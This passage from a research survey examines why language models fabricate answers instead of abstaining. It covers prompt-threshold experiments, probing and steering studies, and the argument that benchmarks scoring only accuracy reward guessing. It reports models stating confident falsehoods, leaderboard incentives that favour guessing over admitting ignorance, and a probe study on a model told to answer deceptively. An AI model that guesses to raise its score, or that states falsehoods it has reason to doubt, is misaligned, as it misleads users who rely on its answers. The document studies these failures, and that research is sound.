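Moon separated the offer to abstain from the stakes, which most of these prompts combine. The main experiment used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), from three stages of their post-training. Each version answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

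The table shows how often the twelve versions abstained on average.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention when the prompt did not mention scoring, so its effect did not come from the models responding to the stakes.

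Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. Moon therefore looked at eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In four of them, abstention with the extra line was only between 38% and 66%, but the higher threshold raised it by at most 3.4 points.

The extra line both offers a way to abstain and forbids any other kind of reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Results with other wordings suggest that the offer matters more. At a threshold of 0.75, asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, with no threshold or penalty, raised it to 55%. Stating the rule as point penalties gave 24%, and two paraphrases of the threshold gave 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain therefore led to more abstention than any threshold or penalty wording that Moon tried on its own.

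This fits Petrocelli's first experiment, in which telling people they could leave the page blank made a difference even without a penalty for bad reasons. It also resembles Ling and colleagues' result that models readily choose "Unknown" when a logic puzzle offers it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved models' choices of when to answer by combining stated payoffs with a request for confidence and advice about honesty. According to Moon, the *I-CALM* results were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that models' behavior depends on whether abstaining earns anything, but little on how much.

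The extra line also made the models withhold many answers worth giving. At a threshold of 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. For comparison, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and kept the answers whose probability exceeded the threshold. This kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, this method scored about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the extra line.

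How well an outside threshold works depends on the questions used for this conversion. When Moon worked out the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the outside threshold did worse at 0.75 than abstaining on every question. A company that wants to control errors this way should test its conversion on the kind of questions its users ask.

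### Decisions that contradict each other

Moon also checked whether a model's decisions on each question were consistent across thresholds. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it must estimate that its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Unless that estimate changes, answering the same question at a threshold of 0.9 is a contradiction.

Without the extra line, the models contradicted themselves in this way on 13.5% of the questions, averaged over five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The rate ranged from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the finished OLMo 3. The low rate is weak evidence that OLMo 2 was consistent, because it answered almost every question at a threshold of 0.75 and so had few abstentions to reverse.

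These contradictions don't prove that the models ignored the threshold. Mentioning a high threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances of being right, and any small change in wording can alter a close decision. Moon always used each model's most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause the contradictions.

With the extra line, contradictions fell to 2% of questions on average, because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. They may have done so because their confidence was low, since a model that gives almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. For this to explain the finished OLMo 3's abstentions, its confidence would have to be that low on 483 of the 500 questions. When the prompt forbade abstention, it got 32% of those right, so such low confidence would have been reasonable for many of them,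 but not for all.

### Supplying the odds

Moon put the probability that the answer was correct in the prompt, so the model didn't have to estimate it. Each model saw a question, its own earlier answer, and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%." After reading the scoring rule, it had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. At 70%, it should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when the threshold is 0.9. At 95%, it should give the answer in both cases, and at 40%, it should abstain in both.

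Moon measured how much more inclined the models were to answer at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.9. The score is this difference for probabilities where the rule called for a change, minus the same difference for probabilities where it did not. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The twelve versions averaged 0.037 on 50 questions.

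The measure gives low scores to models that respond gradually. A model that changed its decision around the right probabilities, but with a moderately gentle slope, would score only 0.22. The twelve versions scored far below even that. The test also did not fully remove the influence of the models' own estimates, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted theirs about as heavily as the supplied probability. But OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, and its three versions still scored only between 0.037 and 0.093.

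When Moon removed the real question and described only a quiz contestant with a candidate answer, the average rose to 0.182, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that models reason better about a gamble presented without a question. Some larger models also did well with real questions: Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when these two models had to decide whether to answer without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could compare a given probability with a threshold, but mostly did not make the comparison without being given one.

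### Why more abstention is not enough

Suppose the visitor who asked about the bridge tells the barman that he may say "I don't know", and he says it. She has learned that he needed permission. To learn whether he cares about the consequences of misleading her, she would have to give him the same permission twice, once when she is just curious and once when she is about to have the date carved in stone. If he answers just as freely both times, the stakes have made no difference to him, even if he often admits ignorance.

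When a prompt states a penalty and also offers a way to abstain, a model may abstain often just because of the offer. To measure the penalty's effect, researchers have to vary its size while keeping the offer fixed. They also have to check which answers disappear, because a model that abstains at random makes fewer mistakes without being more selective about which answers it gives.

A good score doesn't show that a model is responding to the threshold either. At a threshold of 0.75 and without the extra line, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.33, well above the 0 for always abstaining. But its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold. It abstained on 40% of the questions at 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9. It answered enough questions correctly to score well anyway, so a test at 0.75 alone would have made it look responsive.

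Zong and colleagues use a sensible check on which answers a model withholds when it abstains: they then require it to give a best guess. The model has been withholding good answers if most of these guesses are right, but it was usually right to abstain if most are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini allow a similar comparison. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the model got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. When it was instructed never to abstain and told that abstentions would count as wrong, it declined only 1.5%. Correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong ones to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

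These guesses are not bullshit, because the prompt asked for them. Since the prompt both asked for guesses and said that mistakes carried no penalty, we can't tell whether GPT-5-mini would have guessed as freely if the prompt had said only that there was no penalty.

### Reconciling the results

Kalai and colleagues' four models became more cautious as the threshold rose, while Moon's did not. Different questions don't fully explain this. Moon also gave the four finished small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same test, with the same wording, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The finished OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the questions at 0.75 and 86% at 0.9, and all 24 answers it gave at 0.75 were wrong. Because the wording and subject matter were so similar, the most likely explanation is that the frontier models are more capable, although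 they also reason at length before answering.

Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues found almost no adjustment in models that were also large and often reasoned at length. But the prompts differed. Kalai and colleagues told a model to abstain below a stated probability, while Wang's and Mohamadi's teams, like Wu and colleagues, gave the scoring in points and left the model to work out the probability this implied.

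*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that wording matters. The researchers told GPT-4o and three large open models to abstain when their confidence was below a given percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100. As the percentage rose, GPT-4o abstained more, and the answers it still gave were more often correct. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o had barely responded to a penalty of 8 points, and its GPQA score moved only from −3.34 to −3.21.

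GPT-4o did not follow the percentage closely, though. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered every question, because each had four options and even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right. One reason may be that the prompt described abstaining as seeking advice from an oracle, a model that knows all the answers, which sounds better than admitting ignorance.

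The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma's abstentions did follow its confidence. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use a threshold. It is also hard to predict how a model will respond to an ordinary user from its success under a prompt chosen to make it abstain.

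Kumaran and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues, used factual questions from SimpleQA, whereas the experiments that found little response used mathematics problems and exam questions. A model may find it easier to recognize that it can't recall an obscure date than that it has made a mistake in a chain of reasoning. This would not explain why Wang and colleagues' models kept answering when their own stated confidence was too low. But because the successful experiments used both percentage thresholds and factual questions, nobody can yet tell which of them helped. A small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that stating penalties works about as well as stating rewards for abstention, which counts against wording as the main cause of the difference in results.

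The evidence so far suggests that large models can adjust to a stated threshold on factual questions, though imprecisely, and that small open models mostly respond to the offer to abstain. Moon's results cover short factual questions and open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so they should not count as evidence about GPT-5 or its successors. The twelve versions in the main experiment also share much of their training, which makes them closer to a few families than to twelve independent cases.

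Researchers could settle much of this by asking the same frontier models the same questions while stating the penalty in points, as a reward for abstaining, and as a percentage. They could also tell the models how likely each answer is to be correct, as Moon did. If Gemini 3 Pro withheld an answer after being told that it was 80% likely to be correct and that the threshold was 90%, its losses at the highest penalty would come from overconfidence. If it gave the answer anyway, better calibration alone would not make it more careful.

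## What happens inside the model between knowing and saying

A model may give a date under one prompt and say it doesn't know under another, even though its parameters are the same. The prompt might have changed what the model treats as true, or only what it says. Similarly, a witness under police pressure to answer may come to believe that the car was red, or may say so only to end the interview.

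A model's replies alone can't show whether a prompt changes what the model believes or only what it says. Even the multiple-choice questions that Liang and colleagues use to estimate a model's beliefs only produce more replies. Researchers therefore also examine the numbers a network computes before it answers. So far, their results suggest that prompts mostly change what models say, but the most direct experiment partly builds that result into its method.

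### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for that token, called activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has 2,304 activations for each token at each layer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. To build one that detects unanswerable questions, researchers run the model on questions with and without answers and record the activations h at one layer. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make

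w · h + b

positive for the unanswerable questions and negative for the others. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its own weight and the results are added up. They often score the probe by how reliably it ranks new unanswerable questions above answerable ones, with 0.5 for guessing.

The weights also define a direction, a particular way all the activations can change together. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing and see whether the reply changes. In ablation, they remove a direction or a part of the network. Steering and ablation can show whether the model uses the information a probe detects.

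### Problems that have no solution

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. For each model, they trained a knowledge probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a verbalization probe to predict whether the model's reply treated it as solvable.

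In one altered problem, the task was to count the licence plates with two different letters that are also the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1170. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe indicated that the model was treating it as solvable.

Across the seven models, the knowledge probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87 and the verbalization probe between 0.83 and 0.94. The similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the models fabricated a solution to an unsolvable problem instead of abstaining, the verbalization probe's output changed more than the knowledge probe's.

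Xiros and colleagues also varied the prompt. The table shows how often each probe's verdict on unsolvable problems changed, compared with a prompt that just asked for a solution. The ranges cover all seven models.

| Added to the prompt | Only verbalization changed | Only knowledge changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may answer "unsolvable" | 19–35% | 7–18% | 2–11% |
| The same, and the problem is very likely unsolvable | 27–55% | 8–13% | 7–20% |

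The paper concludes that prompts mainly change what models say about solvability and have little effect on what they know. But the researchers trained the probes in a way that favours this result. They pooled all the prompts, and an unsolvable problem had the same knowledge label whatever the prompt or the model's reply. The knowledge probe therefore learned to ignore both, while the verbalization probe learned to follow the reply. A fairer test would be to train the knowledge probe under one prompt and check whether it still works under another.

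The timing is better evidence. In the models that write out their reasoning before they answer, solvability was readable near the start of the reasoning and stayed about as readable throughout, but the model's verdict became readable only gradually. Some trace of the defect was therefore present well before the model settled on an answer.

Steering gave mixed results. In Qwen3-4B, pushing hard along the verbalization direction, or along both directions together, made the model abandon 60–80% of the solvable problems, compared with about 1% normally. Pushing only at tokens where the knowledge probe detected an unsolvable problem avoided most of this damage and still increased abstention on the unsolvable ones. A larger Qwen model responded similarly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, the pushes changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength. Researchers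 can therefore read the information in those two models, but the experiment found no evidence that the models use it.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can also give a false answer when it has the right one stored. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated these errors from ignorance in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six responses were right, and as not knowing it if none was. They excluded the few questions that a model got right only some of the time.

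They then repeated the known questions with extra text in front. "Truthful" prompts demanded accuracy, "persona" prompts imitated different kinds of speaker, and "realistic" prompts resembled ordinary requests. The "Alice and Bob" prompt described a hard test that Bob only needed to pass, where guessing was better than leaving a blank. It also contained deliberate typos. The table shows how often the models got these questions wrong.

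| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

The Alice and Bob prompt combines pressure to answer with low stakes, yet it produced at most 2.7 percentage points more errors than prompts demanding accuracy, so most of the errors seem to come from changing the wording at all. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when a prompt asked it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Some of these failures may also reflect a loose definition of knowledge, since a model that answers correctly six times can still get the seventh wrong. The new prompts also included only one worked example, compared with three in the originals.

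Steering, which pushes the activations towards those typical of correct answers, fixed 13–21% of the errors on known questions but only 5–7% on unknown ones. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, because steering can't supply a missing fact and so should work better where the model has stored the answer.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. In those cases the prompt changed which answer the model favoured, and didn't just stop it from voicing a doubt. Such an error is closer to a slip of the tongue than to the barman's bluff, because the barman never knew the date.

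### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Finding a fact in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods such as probing, warns that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses. Similarly, if a dated photograph of a bridge's opening hangs behind a bar, anyone who searches the bar could find the date, but a barman who has never looked at the photograph doesn't know it.

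*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network's state that corresponded to the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

A probe may also pick up something about the question that has little to do with the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. In Qwen3-1.7B, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points. The gain was larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, at 7.4 points in Qwen and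 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Xiros and colleagues' knowledge probe needs the same comparison, because removing a fact from a maths problem may change the wording in ways a probe could detect.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see the answer change. A random change of the same size should have much less effect, and the model's answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

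In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how a model handles questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated invented things from real ones perfectly. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations along the average difference between the two groups, it refused less often and fabricated more. Pushing them along a direction based on typical opening words, such as "Unfortunately" versus "The", cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%. When the researchers turned this direction 15 degrees towards one associated with refusal, the model declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of questions about more plausible ones, while wrongly declining about 2% of questions about real things.

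The failed push shows that even a perfect probe is weak evidence about what drives a reply. The model may still use the difference between real and invented things. As Galeone and colleagues point out, many directions separate the two groups equally well, and the network may use one that they did not push.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, they compared the features that mattered most to the probe with those that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% were the same. Removing the shared features flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing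 random ones flipped 1%.

Even the shared features affected how likely the model was to say "true" regardless of the facts, not how honest it was. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", without making the model more accurate.

### Familiar names

The best-known account of what determines whether a model answers is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. It found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. When the model recognizes a name, other features suppress this group and the model answers.

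Haiku replied that it could find no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers strengthened the features for known names and answers, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes made it reply with a word such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can explain some fabrications. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors, Haiku said it did not know, without any intervention.

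Recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have weakened the signal that should have stopped the model from answering. This failure differs from one in which the model detects that it lacks the answer and gives one anyway. The barman would make a similar mistake if he had heard so much about the bridge that he assumed he knew when it opened.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this account. They had to change the features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are drawn from those successes.

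But similar features exist in other models. A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that respond to recognized or unrecognized films, songs, cities and basketball players. Strengthening the feature for unrecognized names made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, while strengthening the one for recognized names made it refuse slightly less often. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The Gemma features came from the version that had only been pretrained, so post-training probably linked refusal to features that already existed.

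Later work suggests that part of this mechanism controls only how a reply begins. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations along a direction linked to refusal, every reply began like a refusal, but only about a third ended up refusing. The rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model starts to answer, not the information stored in it.

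Qwen's trigger for refusing was also crude. All 147 questions it refused were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them mentioned a year. It never refused an obscure question about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong man.

Some models answer confidently even when the subject is unfamiliar. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying prominence. Many refused more often when the person was obscure, but some never refused and always wrote a confident biography. Fame alone also doesn't explain which falsehood a model picks. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models compared pairs of scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The errors seemed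 to come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an institution. Haiku's attribution of the paper to Karpathy fits this pattern, since he and the paper are both closely associated with deep learning.

### Early commitment and late abstention

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

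Just before a model writes its first token, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score for a token that would begin an abstention from the highest score for any other token. The model leans towards answering if this margin is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. The sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

To find the parts responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open or close all the gates. Most gates moved under this pressure, and the components whose gates did not move formed the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those whose gates stayed open are called commitment-promoting, and those whose gates stayed shut are called abstention-promoting.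 The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier in the network.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group up to three times. They counted a positive margin as an answer.

| Change to the network | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

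Both groups affect the decision, but amplifying either one reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold eliminated almost all unnecessary abstention. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components still left some unsupported answers, even at a thousand times normal strength. The paper infers that models fabricate because the abstention-promoting components act late and too weakly to reverse the earlier commitment. However, such extreme amplification overwhelms nearly everything else the network has computed, so these results are weak evidence of how strong the components are in normal use.

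Ablating the "commitment-promoting" components made the models answer more often, the opposite of the expected effect. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and removing the same number of random components did less than half as much damage. The components therefore seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, which makes "commitment-promoting" a misleading name.

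This answers the objection about unused information better than any probe could. The models normally use these components to decide whether to answer, and they decide worse without them. But they don't use all the information the components carry. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. A classifier trained on the same number of other components did no better than the margin, by a rough average of the published results.

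### Errors that look like knowledge

Some falsehoods leave no such trace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes errors that depend on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably drawing on a real association between him and the city, while one that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has nothing to draw on.

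The researchers sorted the errors by blocking information about the named person from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as based on an association. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 errors were based on an association and 7,381 were not.

Methods that detect falsehoods from a model's internal state or its confidence scored 0.86–0.93 on the errors without an association. On errors like the one about Obama, they scored only 0.48–0.69 for Llama, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing. Those errors looked almost the same as correct answers inside the network. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

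A probe of this kind could therefore tell the librarian from the barman, who has no date to recall, but not from the postman, since those two are both sincerely repeating dates they once read.

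## Tests that reward guessing

Many models have some internal sign that they lack an answer, yet they answer anyway. They acquired this habit in training, so researchers have looked for an explanation in what developers reward. The best-known proposal comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares models to students in an exam. It argues that pretraining leaves a model prone to plausible falsehoods, and that the tests developers care about then favour models that guess over models that admit ignorance. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, which includes the experiments with stated penalties.

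### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

Errors in the training text can't fully explain such answers, because the argument holds even if the text has no errors. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but pretraining optimizes for predicting new text, which such a model would do badly.

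The proof relates generating statements to judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort the pile, because it assigns every statement a probability. It counts a statement as valid if the probability is above a cut-off and as an error if not. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If m is the share of the pile that the model misjudges, then the share of its own output that is false is at least

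2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the training text lies above the cut-off and how often the model's output does. If both corrections are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its rate of misjudgement.

The bound holds because both kinds of misjudgement lead to false output. If the model counts a falsehood as valid, it gives it a probability above the cut-off and will sometimes produce it. If the model counts many true statements as errors, much of the training text lies below the cut-off. A calibrated model's output must fall below the cut-off about as often, but there are too few true statements to account for more than a little of that output, so the rest is false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make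 up half of the pile.

For each person's birthday, one date is correct and 364 are wrong. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can't tell the correct date from the others, and it misjudges about half of the pile. Doubling that rate gives about 100%, so nearly every date it produces for such people will be wrong. Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words.

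Researchers can also use the training text to estimate how many facts it leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) does this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species new to her. Similarly, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the text indicates how often the model will encounter a fact it has never seen.

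The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can abstain. Let s be the share of facts that appear once, N the number of training examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and the text contains a billion examples about birthdays, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term would be about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate would be much lower.

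The facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorizes every birthday it has seen, including those it has seen once, and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is close to the minimum, so the bound can't be much improved. This learner also abstains about unfamiliar people, but only as often as the training text does, which is probably not very often. The 2026 LessWrong post *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate* points out that a sentence that begins by mentioning someone's birthday usually goes on to give a date.

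Kalai and colleagues derive the bound for birthdays by assuming that no pattern connects one answer with another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same things as the training text. They expect more errors where the last two assumptions fail. A poorly calibrated model, however, can have an error rate below the bound. They argue that pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But δ may not stay small after post-training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

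The proof covers models that have only been pretrained and doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it isn't calibrated in their sense.

Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, returned to Kalai and Vempala's original setting and found a simpler condition, which is how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. They call this innovation. If true statements are rare among the unseen ones, and nothing in the training data indicates which they are, then most of the model's new statements are very likely false, and more training data does not fix this. The second assumption is a strong one. A model that has learned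 to add can state a correct sum it has never seen, so the result applies much better to arbitrary facts such as birthdays than to arithmetic. The model can also still abstain, because "I don't know" hardly counts as a new statement.

### Why a guess never scores worse

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it didn't learn the answer in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the threshold rule with a penalty of zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score, and raises it if the guess has any chance of being right.

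Even guesses that are almost always wrong raise a model's score on a test that doesn't penalize errors. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about ten right and state about 3,640 false dates. It will still score about ten points higher than a model that admits it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 to find out how common this scoring is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which consists of software repair tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

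The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 points for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but a model could get a perfect score on that measure by answering every question wrong with 0% confidence.

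The count of nine out of ten somewhat overstates the problem. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions such as avoiding commas, which requires little knowledge. A failed repair in SWE-bench is also less misleading than an invented date, because the programmer can run the tests. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, similarly says that attempts that might fail can be useful in programming, but that nobody should make up facts.

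Some newer tests penalize fabrication. In its version of a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change in this way, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh all the scores that reward guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out.

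| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini (with reasoning) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead of GPT-5 mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It was right on about 24% of the questions it answered, compared with 46% for GPT-5 mini. With a penalty of one point for each error, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5 mini −4.

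The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so comparing them can't show the effect of guessing alone. The *Nature* paper's experiment with GPT-5-mini isolates that effect better because it used a single model. Telling the model never to abstain slightly raised its accuracy and greatly increased its errors.

The *Nature* paper also tested a consistency check as a remedy. Such checks can catch guesses because a guessing model often contradicts itself, as DeepSeek did about Kalai's birthday. The check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. Under open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, the check improved the score.

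Withholding answers can lower a model's accuracy but raise its score on a test that penalizes errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, and a check withholds 35 of the wrong answers and 3 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 40% to 37%, but with one point per right answer and a one-point penalty per error, the score rises from −20 to 12.

### Do benchmarks cause fabrication?

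A proof that guessing raises a model's test score doesn't show that tests caused any model to guess. In a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark usually measures a model after training, so it could cause fabrication only if it influenced how developers train or select their models and the resulting rewards made the models guess.

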